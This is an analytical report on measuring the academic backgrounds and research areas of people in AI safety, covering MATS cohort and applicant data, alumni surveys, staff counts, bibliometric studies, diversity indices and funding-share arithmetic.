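MATS chooses mentors first and then finds fellows to suit them, so each research area's share of a cohort depends heavily on which mentors MATS picked. The shares may differ from what prospective fellows most wanted to study. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have about 80 places.

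#### Later cohorts

*MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that the summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. MATS (2025) published a list of that cohort's projects labelled by research track, so anyone can work out each track's share by hand.

The disciplinary mix can depend on whether projects or fellows are counted. Three fellows worked together on whether a model can undermine its own training by avoiding certain actions, while Bruce W. Lee worked alone on getting AI agents to report their own bad behaviour. Both projects are labelled "Oversight & Control". They have equal weight in a count by project, but the first has three times the weight in a count by fellow. The count by fellow is probably more comparable with the winter 2023–24 figures, which describe fellows' research.

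Some labels are also debatable. MATS put a project on reducing sabotage of research by AI systems under "Evaluations", though its aim sounds more like control. An analyst should record MATS's label and put any label of their own in a separate column, so readers can see how much the result depends on relabeling.

By summer 2026, MATS had changed its tracks. Applicants chose from Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure, and nearly everything that MATS had called interpretability, evaluations or control would now fall under Empirical. Applicants could also choose several tracks, so the offers by track in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* add up to 186, although only 126 people received offers. To continue the older series, an analyst would have to work from the individual projects.

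### Degree level

Both MATS retrospectives report fellows' level of education in two ways, one counting only completed degrees and the other including degrees in progress. For doctorates, the two ways give opposite trends:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a doctorate | 13% | 10% |
| Completed a doctorate or working on one | 23% | 28% |

In the first row, the number of people falls from about eight to six, and in the second it rises from about 14 to 18. Neither change is large enough to mean much. But a report that used the first definition one year and the second the next would show the share with doctorates more than doubling, from 13 to 28 percent.

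Degree level is a poor substitute for discipline. One fellow in the summer cohort said that without MATS they would have been working on a thesis in pure mathematics, but in the published figures they are counted only as a doctoral student, the same as someone writing a thesis on machine learning. Rocket and colleagues come closest to naming fields in their description of the ideal candidate for the winter program, who would have done postgraduate-level technical research in a subject such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. That describes the people MATS hoped to attract, and MATS also encouraged people who didn't fit the description to apply.

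The figures therefore can't show whether John Wentworth's account of recruitment was wrong, as one critic claimed, about the technical background of MATS fellows. Wentworth had seen some of the fellows at first hand as a MATS mentor in summer 2023. The winter report shows that 41 percent of fellows had no degree above a bachelor's and were not studying for one. MATS did not publish what the other 59 percent studied or how well they did, so it is unclear whether they had the kind of skill he associates with a physics postdoc.

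### Degrees among MATS applicants

A longer series covers the people who applied. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives education levels for five cohorts, from summer 2024 (cohort 6) to summer 2026 (cohort 10). The page is on a generic web host and names no author or publisher. It describes the selection process as if from inside MATS, but anyone who wants to cite it should first ask MATS to confirm that the page is its own. The study of MATS research streams discussed earlier seems to belong to the same set of analyses and needs the same check. Until then, only the aggregate figures are worth using, and only provisionally:

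| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | *Sum of the shares* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | *98%* |
| 7 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | *98%* |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | *98%* |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | *101%* |
| 10 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | *75%* |

The sums, which are not on the original page, show that the shares for cohort 10 leave out a quarter of the 2026 applicants to MATS, about 550 people. This is probably because the charts exclude applicants with no recorded education level, according to the page's notes. Without the sums, it looks as if people with doctorates almost stopped applying that year.

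The doctoral share in cohort 10 was between 8 percent, if none of the missing applicants had doctorates, and 33 percent, if all of them did. That range includes the values for all four earlier cohorts, so the table doesn't show whether the share fell sharply, stayed the same or kept rising.

The shares for the other education levels suggest that the collapse in the doctoral share is mostly a recording error. If a random quarter of applicants had left the question blank, every group would have shrunk by about a quarter. The bachelor's share would have fallen from 35 to about 26 percent and the master's share from 36 to 27, but they were 35 and 32 percent. The doctoral share fell by 20 points, the master's share by four and the "no college" share by two, which together nearly match the 25 percent that is missing.

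One possible cause is that the new application form worded the doctoral option differently and the software failed to recognise it. This is a guess, but a similar error has already occurred in this set of analyses. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a change in a software library silently left several columns of the data empty until the analysts noticed and fixed it.

Correcting the shares requires checking the original answers, which only MATS can do. The usual quick fix, dropping the blanks and recalculating the shares from the remaining 75 percent, would make things worse because it would present 11 percent as the corrected doctoral share. Recalculating works only when the people with missing answers resemble the rest, and these people probably don't.

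In the table, the bachelor's share of applicants fell by nine points from cohort 6 to cohort 9, and the doctoral share rose by eight. The number of applicants with doctorates grew from about 237 to 363, while the whole pool grew by only 9 percent. The written summary on the same page describes the opposite, a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, in which the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly.

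### Alumni surveys

Unlike admission figures, surveys of former fellows can show who is still in the field. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 40 percent of respondents, a master's for another 40 percent and a doctorate for 20 percent. The published results do not include the subjects of those degrees.

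According to the survey, 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment work, either in a job or internship (49 percent) or independently (29 percent). Because only 46 percent of alumni responded, the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 percent (78 percent of 46 percent), if every non-respondent had left the field, to 90 percent, if every non-respondent had stayed.

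Neither extreme is likely, but the survey figure is probably too high. Someone who left for an unrelated job has less reason to answer a questionnaire from an AI safety program. If people from outside computer science are also more likely to leave, a survey like this would make the alumni look less varied than the intake, even if it asked about their fields.

A few errors can also change a percentage a lot when the counts are small. MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4 percent after removing four people. Two were from outside the cohorts under study, and two had answered after the period covered by the statistics.

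A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. The MATS analysis covers 106 of them and gives no response rate. According to the analysis, people who chose to answer are more likely to be engaged and successful, so its results are best read as an upper bound.

The analysis also seems to contain an error. Its table of outcomes adds up to about 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people would then have to be in both groups. Some overlap is reasonable, because a safety team at a large AI company could count as either, but an overlap of three-quarters of respondents is hard to believe.

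As with the applicant table, the summary disagrees with the data. It gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but every cohort in the table is at 83 percent or higher. It also says that respondents credited MATS with improving their skills less often than with connections and credentials, but the most common answer was better research or technical skill, which 32 respondents chose, compared with 24 for professional connections. These outcome figures need to be checked against the original answers before anyone uses them.

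### Other programs

Figures on trainees' backgrounds are hard to find for most other programs that bring people into AI safety. These include ARENA, SPAR, AI Safety Camp (which organises part-time research teams online), LASR Labs (a research program in London) and the Anthropic Fellows program (through which Anthropic supports outside researchers). Some of these programs teach or expect machine-learning skills and others take a wider range of people, so an analyst can't assume that their intake resembles that of MATS.

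Programs can differ widely in their research areas. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, reportedly planned for two-thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance, including its technical side. At MATS that summer, at least four of the 40 mentors worked on governance. Counting only MATS trainees would therefore make governance look like a much smaller part of the field than counting trainees from both programs. These figures describe research areas rather than academic backgrounds, and ERA's governance fellows could have trained in computer science.

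Adding programs together also brings back double counting. Liokumovich, the mathematician in the 2024 PIBBSS cohort, is also listed as a fellow on MATS's page for the previous winter. In the 2024 alumni survey, one former MATS fellow was working on a project at AI Safety Camp and another had since been through ARENA. Anyone who combines programs needs to match people by name, and should report both the number of places and the number of individuals.

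Looking people up one by one works for a program of 20 fellows, but it is slow for one of 98 and impossible for applicants. Programs could supply most of the missing data by publishing one small table a year with the number of applicants, offers and fellows by subject of highest degree, including a row for "unknown". MATS already asks applicants about their background. The totals would not identify anyone if programs combined subjects with only one or two people into a single row.

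## Counting the whole field: staff lists, surveys and publications

Fellowship reports describe people on their way into AI safety. To estimate the disciplinary mix of those already working in it, analysts have listed organisations' staff, surveyed researchers and searched the research literature. Each method covers different people, and hardly any of the published results include the subjects people trained in.

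### Staff lists

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He listed about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones. He made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff in each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research.

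He also put each organisation in a single category. Without three bodies that closed in 2024, the rows of his technical table add up as follows:

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Thirteen smaller categories | 110 | 18% |
| **Total** | **604** | **100%** |

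McAleese describes the miscellaneous category as mostly experimental work that covers several areas or is hard to classify. It includes nearly a third of the technical staff, so the other categories' shares are imprecise. Interpretability, for example, accounts for 20 percent of all technical staff but 29 percent of those with a specific category. The miscellaneous category includes Google DeepMind, which has an interpretability team, and MATS, which mainly trains people.

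Giving each organisation one category causes errors in the named areas too. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability. If half of them work on something else, interpretability's share of the field falls from 20 to 17 percent.

Research areas are weak evidence of people's backgrounds. McAleese's "interdisciplinary" category has 10 FTEs, half of them at PIBBSS, which is less than 2 percent of the technical field, but people from other disciplines also work in the other categories. When Anthropic was much smaller, an employee informally checked the backgrounds of 24 technical staff. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. Computer science was the most common subject among the other twelve. Nobody could have inferred this mix from a label such as "interpretability". Anthropic has since grown so much that these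 figures are a poor guide to its staff today.

The non-technical list is no better at showing discipline. Most of its 489 FTEs are under "governance" (223) or "research" (161), and either category could consist of lawyers, economists, philosophers or computer scientists. Some of the FTEs may not belong on the list. In 2022 a reader told McAleese that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both in Cambridge, had at most a few non-technical researchers between them who focused on AI safety. The 2025 list gives the Leverhulme centre alone 25 FTEs. How strictly a list defines AI safety work probably affects its count of philosophers and social scientists most, since many of them work at academic centres with broad interests.

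The number of safety staff at AI companies is even less certain. McAleese counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and put OpenAI's technical total at 15. Olson (2026) made a rough count for a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and reportedly found about 373 safety staff at four companies, including some 200 at OpenAI. Replacing McAleese's 15 with 200 would raise the language-model category from 14 to 34 percent of the technical field. Olson counted later and probably used a broader definition of safety work, so both figures could be reasonable.

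Staff lists are still a good place to find names. An analyst could draw 100 people at random from the team pages and look up the subject of each person's highest degree. If 20 had trained outside computing, the estimated share for everyone on those pages would be 20 percent, give or take about eight points. This would take a few days and would measure background directly.

### Carrying today's staff back into the past

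McAleese also drew a graph of the field's growth since 2010. He had only one staff figure for each organisation, so he assigned that figure to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTEs on his list, so the graph includes 30 DeepMind safety researchers in 2010.

His 2022 version of the analysis used a different rule. Each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size:

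staff in a given year = 1 + (current staff − 1) × (years since founding) / (organisation's current age).

For Google DeepMind, the two rules give these histories:

| Year | Flat rule (2025 version) | Linear rule (2022 version) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 |
| 2015 | 30 | 11 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |

The flat rule makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow. Applied to McAleese's 2025 table, it gives 56 technical FTEs in 2015, more than half of them at Google DeepMind. A reader who remembered that period thought there had been at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The linear rule gives about 25 FTEs for the same organisations, assuming that those that later closed grew steadily until they closed.

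Changing the rule also changes the measured mix. In 2015, MIRI was the only organisation listed under agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals. Its share of the technical field that year is 18 percent under the flat rule and 26 percent under the linear rule, so the choice of rule affects how steeply agent foundations appears to have declined since then.

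Neither rule relies on evidence of past staff numbers. McAleese points out that a straight line is wrong for an organisation that grows quickly and then levels off. It is also wrong for one that shrinks. Both rules start from the year an organisation was founded, but a general AI company may not have hired safety researchers until later.

The flat rule also misses changes in disciplinary mix within an organisation, such as a laboratory replacing ten mathematicians with ten engineers. It holds each organisation's staff count and category constant, so the measured mix can change only when an organisation opens or closes.

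Comparing McAleese's two published totals avoids that problem but creates another, because his 2022 estimate doesn't match what his 2025 lists imply for that year. In 2022 he estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, a technical share of 75 percent. Applying the flat rule to his 2025 lists instead gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs for 2022, a share of 57 percent. The technical share in 2025 was about 55 percent, so the published totals suggest a rapid move away from technical work, and perhaps from machine learning, while the lists show almost no change.

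Some of the 194 extra non-technical FTEs for 2022 work at organisations missing from the earlier list, and others represent hiring since then. The lists don't show how many belong to each group, so the real fall in the technical share could have been large or close to zero. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that estimate to over 100. The flat rule accounts for part of the increase, but he had also found organisations he previously missed.

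Old team pages would be better evidence than either rule. Web archives keep dated copies of many of them, so an analyst could count the people listed each year and look up their degrees.

### Surveys of working researchers

A survey could measure background with one question about the subject of each person's highest degree. Bo and colleagues surveyed AI safety and ethics researchers and asked about their level of education, but not the subject. They also asked each person to write down a "specific discipline", but their examples included model evaluation and policy, which are research areas.

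Bo and colleagues' 93 respondents were 34 percent Technical, 28 percent Sociotechnical, 27 percent Governance and 11 percent Normative. These shares partly reflect how the team recruited. Besides recruiting through a conference, they searched for authors in underrepresented areas, and approached recent contributors to the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* to find more Normative researchers.

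The answer options may also have shifted the shares. The Technical option listed "AI safety/alignment" among its examples, and the Normative option listed philosophy, ethics theory and conceptual work, so a philosopher who works on alignment could have chosen either.

Forum recruiting has a different bias. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for their company, AE Studio, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so the response rate is unknown.

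A survey posted on a forum can misstate a field's disciplinary mix if people in some disciplines are more likely to read the forum. Suppose a field has 500 machine-learning specialists and 100 people from other disciplines. If 20 percent of the specialists see the post and answer, but only 5 percent of the others do, the survey gets responses from 100 specialists and five others. The others then appear to make up about 5 percent of the field, when they make up about 17 percent.

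The bias could go either way. An economist at a policy institute may never visit LessWrong, while a self-taught theorist with no academic post may read it every day. AE Studio also promised $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response, and its recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, let respondents vote on which charities should benefit. That would appeal most to people who already support those organisations.

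Berg and colleagues report respondents' age, sex, politics, personality and moral values, but not their field of training. Over 55 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and respondents had expected their colleagues to be less keen on the idea. In optional written answers, several people asked for more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. These answers show some demand for other disciplines among LessWrong readers who work on alignment, but not how many people from those disciplines are already in the field.

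Some surveys have entry requirements that exclude people from other disciplines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, some of them safety researchers. Participants needed either graduate-level coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience in it. Philosophers and lawyers with neither were ineligible, so the survey would have missed them however many worked in the field.

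A survey's topic also affects which disciplines its respondents come from. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, had expertise mainly in machine learning and computer science. The survey's report attributes this to the technical subject.

An older survey of AI experts, posted online in 2025 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), comes closest to the right question. It includes a question about each respondent's "main home academic discipline", with eight options:

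| Discipline | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 107 | 63% |
| Philosophy | 20 | 12% |
| Psychology and cognitive science | 14 | 8% |
| Mathematics and physics | 10 | 6% |
| Engineering outside computing | 6 | 4% |
| Biology, physiology and neuroscience | 3 | 2% |
| Other or none | 10 | 6% |

The respondents were experts on AI generally, so the figures are not an estimate of the disciplinary mix in AI safety. "Home discipline" also reflects a person's department more than their training, so a physicist who now teaches computer science would probably answer "computer science". But the list takes seconds to complete, and future surveys of safety researchers could use it alongside a question about degree subject.

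### Publications

Bibliometric studies, which count publications and the links between them, cover far more people than any survey. Papers rarely state what their authors studied, so researchers infer discipline from other evidence, such as the authors' earlier papers, their institutions or departments, the conference where the paper appeared, or the works it cites.

#### Authors' earlier papers

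Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, come closest to measuring background. They collected 101,919 papers on AI posted to a preprint server between 2014 and 2024. They sorted each author's earlier publications by field into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. Authors with at least 90 percent of those publications in one group got only that group's label, and all others got two labels.

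They also trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social concerns, including safety, fairness, health care and misinformation. Such sentences made up an average of 20.9 percent of the analysed text for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists, and 7.8 percent for teams of computer scientists alone.

| Team | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share, 2024 |
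|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| All other teams | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The last row is 100 percent minus the other two. The share of teams that included natural scientists or medical researchers stayed at about a quarter, so the whole shift was between computer scientists and teams with social scientists or humanities scholars. The 3.8 percent slightly understates the role of the social sciences and humanities, because some of the other teams had members from all three groups.

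This is some of the best evidence that the share of outside disciplines has fallen, but it covers societal AI research in general, so a paper on using AI in hospitals counts as much as one on alignment. Social scientists may also have moved to journals and other sites that the study did not cover. The paper's text says that interdisciplinary teams made up about 75 percent of the total, but a figure caption says that most papers came from teams of computer scientists alone. The 75 percent is probably the share from those computer science teams.

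The labelling rule can count people from other disciplines as computer scientists. A psychologist with two psychology papers who moves into AI and publishes 18 computing papers reaches the 90 percent threshold and is labelled a computer scientist. If many people made this move and stayed, the field would look less interdisciplinary each year even though their training had not changed. Labelling people only by the papers they published before their first AI paper would reduce this problem, but many young researchers have no such papers.

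#### Conferences and vocabulary

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined the division between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45 percent used only safety terms, 46 percent used only ethics terms and 9 percent used both.

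Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, and found that 83.1 percent of the links were between people in the same camp. This figure covers only authors with at least two papers in the collection, and 51 percent of those authors had used both vocabularies. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. The three percentages are exactly consistent if there are only two groups, so the calculation probably either left out the authors who had used both vocabularies or assigned each of them to one camp. Either choice makes the division look cleaner than it is.

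Roytburg and Miller call links between the camps "cross-disciplinary", but the term here refers to research area, not background. Two computer scientists who trained together would count as a link across the divide if one worked on fairness and the other on interpretability, but a physicist and a philosopher who both write about deceptive AI would not.

The choice of conferences largely determines which disciplines can appear. Nine of Roytburg and Miller's 12 conferences are for machine learning or language processing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a similar collection of 69,290 papers from ten venues, in which machine learning accounts for 76.5 percent, language processing for 21.1 percent and ethics and society for 2.5 percent. These shares cover all the papers, before any search for those on safety, so ethics venues would probably have a larger share of the papers on safety or ethics. But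 work that philosophers and economists publish in their own journals is not included at all.

Conferences also grow at different rates. According to *Whose Safety?*, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS grew from 1,898 papers in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025, so a rising number of safety papers there could reflect a larger conference. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference. *Whose Safety?* includes 8,616 papers from those two conferences for that year. The missing papers could explain any fall in machine-learning work between 2024 and 2025 in Roytburg and Miller's data.

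#### Institutions and citations

When a paper's authors come from different institutions or departments, an analyst needs a rule for dividing the credit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits an institution with 0.2 of a paper if two of the paper's ten authors work there. The same method would work for departments. If every paper in a collection had four authors from computer science and one from philosophy, philosophy's share would be 20 percent by this method, but 100 percent if the analyst counted every paper with at least one author from philosophy. The choice of rule can change the result several times over, as can the choice between counting all of a grant's leaders and counting only the first.

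Citations can show which disciplines a paper draws on. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses the disciplines of cited and citing papers to measure how interdisciplinary parts of AI are. This is useful for tracing ideas, but a machine-learning paper on flattery by chatbots could cite ten psychology studies without a psychologist among its authors. The overview of research topics in *AI Safety for Everyone* has the same limit because it ranks words in titles and abstracts without identifying who wrote them.

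#### What publication counts miss

Much alignment research never reaches a conference or journal. An early dataset of the field contained 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Roytburg and Miller left out both preprints and forum posts, partly because preprints have not been peer reviewed and could duplicate conference papers. This makes their data cleaner but removes many independent researchers and much of the theoretical and philosophical work that people post online.

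Coverage of company research is also incomplete. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that OpenAlex, a large public index of publications, had sparse coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it added papers from the companies' websites. Work that a company keeps private can't appear in any of these counts.

Counting everything on a company's website gives a short blog post by one person the same weight as a paper that occupied a large team for months. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared three companies by their published output in this way, and its author thought the equal weighting was the comparison's biggest fault. The author suggested using preprints and weighting them by number of authors, which would bring the result closer to a count of people.

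These omissions probably bias the measured mix in opposite directions, because the missing company work is likely to be mostly machine-learning experiments, while the missing forum posts include more theory and philosophy. Nobody has measured either gap well enough to know whether they cancel out.

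## Turning codes into a trend

Once every grant and fellow has a category, an analyst can total each category by year and compare the years. The totals can be numbers of grants or people, dollar amounts, or shares of either, and these measures can move in different directions.

### Counts, dollars and shares

By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given a little over $110 million to work on risks from AI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. About half of that was a single $55 million grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. A coder would probably put the grant under governance, which would then have about half or more of the funder's AI money, even though the grant adds only one entry to a count of grants.

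A grant of that size would still have mattered in 2024, when AI safety funding totaled $111.2 million according to McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Suppose that this money came in 300 grants, and that governance received a fifth of both the grants and the money. The number of grants and the one-fifth share are invented.

| | Before | After one more governance grant of $55M |
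|---|---|---|
| Governance by number of grants | 60 of 300 (20.0%) | 61 of 301 (20.3%) |
| Governance by dollars | $22.2M of $111.2M (20%) | $77.2M of $166.2M (46%) |

The 46 percent share is accurate, but it is poor evidence that funders changed their minds about governance. If nobody made a similar grant the next year, the share would drop back to about 20 percent and look as if funders had lost interest. An easy check is to calculate the dollar share with and without the year's largest grant. If the trend disappears without that grant, the finding is about one grant, and the report should name it.

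Counting awards gives small ones too much weight. Open Philanthropy recorded six hackathon prizes, worth $20,000 in total, in one row. If each prize were counted separately, together they would have six times the weight of the Georgetown centre.

Whether to use shares or amounts also depends on the question. A philosopher looking for a grant cares how many dollars go to philosophy, an amount that can grow even as philosophy's share shrinks. The claim that the field is turning into a branch of machine learning is about shares.

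### Diversity in one number

A diversity index summarises the whole mix, whereas a share describes only one category. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) separates three properties of diversity: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly people are spread among them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). The two classic indices, Simpson's and Shannon's, combine variety and balance but do not measure disparity.

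If pᵢ is the share of people in field i, Simpson's index is

Σ pᵢ²,

which is the chance that two random picks from the group land on the same field, when the same person can come up twice. Dividing 1 by this index gives the effective number of fields. Ten equal fields give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and so ten effective fields.

Shannon's index is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where ln is the natural logarithm. It measures how uncertain an observer would be about the field of a randomly chosen person. Its effective number of fields is e raised to the power H, which again gives ten for ten equal fields.

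The approximate field counts that PIBBSS published for its 2022 fellows are enough to calculate both:

| Field | Fellows | Share (p) | p² | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3466 |
| Complex systems and physics | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.3219 |
| Neuroscience | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.3219 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2846 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.2303 |
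| Chemistry | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1498 |
| Computational social science | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1498 |
| **Total** | **20** | **1.00** | **0.1800** | **1.8049** |

Simpson's figure is 1 / 0.18, or 5.6 effective fields, and Shannon's is e^1.8049, or 6.1. Both are below seven because the fields are unequal in size. Shannon's is higher because it gives more weight to small fields, such as chemistry, which has only one chemist.

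The gap between the two indices can be much wider. For example, one cohort of 30 might have six fellows in each of five fields, while another has twelve in one field and two in each of nine others. Simpson's index gives 5.0 effective fields for both cohorts, while Shannon's gives 5.0 for the first and 7.3 for the second. An analyst who publishes only Simpson's figure would report no difference between a balanced program and one with a dominant field and many small ones.

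#### Merging the categories

Merging the seven PIBBSS fields into three puts twelve fellows in natural science, five in philosophy and three in social science, or 60, 25 and 15 percent. The squared shares add up to 0.445, so the effective number of fields falls from 5.6 to 2.2, even though the twenty fellows are the same.

This happens with any classification that has levels. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) notes that measured diversity changes with how many digits an analyst keeps from medical subject headings or patent classes. An effective number of fields therefore means little without its list of categories. If one report finds 5.6 fields in 2022 and another finds 2.2 in a later year, a reader should compare the two lists first.

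Cohort size has a smaller effect of the same kind. PIBBSS had 20 fellows in 2022 and 12 in 2024. Twelve fellows drawn at random from the 2022 cohort would average a little under five effective fields, compared with 5.6 for the full cohort, because a small group is likely to miss some rare fields. A fairer comparison uses the chance that two *different* fellows share a field. For 2022 that chance is 13.7 percent (52 of 380 ordered pairs), and random smaller groups from the same cohort would give the same figure on average.

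Neither index shows which field is largest. A program with 80 percent machine-learning specialists and 20 percent philosophers gets the same score as one with those figures reversed. A falling index could therefore mean that engineers are becoming dominant, or that physicists are. The share of people from outside machine learning is a more direct measure of whether machine learning is crowding out other disciplines, and an index is a useful second measure.

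#### Adding the distance between fields

Half physicists and half mathematicians score two effective fields, and so do half physicists and half lawyers. Most people would call the second group more diverse. Rao-Stirling diversity, which Rao proposed in 1982 and Stirling developed into a general framework in 2007, allows for this by including a distance between each pair of fields:

Δ = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, added up over all ordered pairs of different fields,

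where dᵢⱼ runs from 0 for identical fields to 1 for the most distant ones. If every distance is 1, Δ is simply 1 minus Simpson's index, or 0.82 for the PIBBSS cohort.

Suppose fields in different broad groups, such as chemistry and economics, are at distance 1. The table shows the effect of three invented distances between fields in the same group, such as chemistry and biology. The last column converts Δ into effective fields using the formula 1/(1 − Δ).

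| Distance within a broad group | Δ | Effective fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

The first row gives the Simpson figure for seven fields, and the last row gives it for three. Merging chemistry and biology into one category is the same as setting the distance between them to zero, so an analyst who uses Simpson's index on a short list has already made strong assumptions about distance, which Rao-Stirling diversity would make explicit.

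But somebody has to supply a distance for each pair of fields, which means 21 distances for seven fields. Bibliometric researchers usually derive them from citations, treating fields as close if they cite similar work. *Interactive Overlays of Journals and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) allows comparisons over time only if the distances come from the same underlying map. If an analyst redraws the map each year, and neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers start citing each other more, the measured diversity of an unchanged cohort will fall.

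*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the index has only two factors and so cannot measure three properties. The distances cover disparity, which leaves the product of the shares to cover both variety and balance. The two imaginary cohorts of 30 support this objection, since they differ in both variety and balance but get the same score on Simpson's index. For a field as small as AI safety, the simplest remedy is to print the full table of shares next to whichever index the analyst prefers.

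### Change within funders and between them

The overall mix can shift without any funder changing its preferences. For example, if funder A gives 10 percent of its money to interdisciplinary work and funder B gives 50 percent, the overall interdisciplinary share falls when A grows and B does not.

| | Year 1: total | Year 1: interdisciplinary | Year 2: total | Year 2: interdisciplinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
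| Funder A | $50M | $5M (10%) | $90M | $9M (10%) |
| Funder B | $20M | $10M (50%) | $20M | $10M (50%) |
| **Both** | **$70M** | **$15M (21%)** | **$110M** | **$19M (17%)** |

The interdisciplinary share falls by about four percentage points, although neither funder changed its policy and interdisciplinary researchers received $4 million more. The fall is entirely due to A's portion of the total rising from 71 to 82 percent.

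An analyst can separate the two kinds of change with a standard formula. Call each funder's part of all the money its weight, and the proportion it gives to interdisciplinary work its rate. Then

change in overall share = Σ (average weight × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in weight),

where the averages are over the two years. The first sum is change within funders and the second is change between them. Here the first sum is zero.

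Suppose A had also cut its interdisciplinary rate from 10 to 5 percent. The overall share would have fallen to 13 percent, a drop of 8.2 points. A's average weight is 0.766, so its cut accounts for 0.766 × 5, or 3.8 points, and the shift in weight towards A accounts for the other 4.4. Attributing the whole drop to A's new policy would make the policy's effect look more than twice as large as it was.

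The two kinds of change can have opposite signs. If A had raised its rate from 10 to 12 percent and B from 50 to 52, the overall share would have fallen from 21 to 19 percent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The between-funder part is probably large in AI safety because Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, is growing fast. The field's overall mix will move towards Coefficient Giving's mix, whatever it funds, unless other funders grow as fast.

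The same arithmetic applies to training programs. PIBBSS had 18 fellows in summer 2023 and 12 in summer 2024, while MATS grew from 60 to about 90, so PIBBSS's share of the two programs' places fell from 23 to 12 percent. Suppose, again with invented shares, that all the PIBBSS fellows and a fifth of those at MATS had trained outside computing in both years. The share of all fellows trained outside computing would have dropped from 38 to 29 percent, even though their number would have been 30 in both summers.

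A funder that opens or closes during the period has no rate in one of the two years, so the formula doesn't directly apply. Analysts usually count the funder's whole effect as between-funder change and show it on a separate line.

### Renamed tracks and funds

All these comparisons assume that a category means the same thing in both years. When category names change, the analyst needs a crosswalk, a table that maps old categories to new ones.

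#### MATS's tracks

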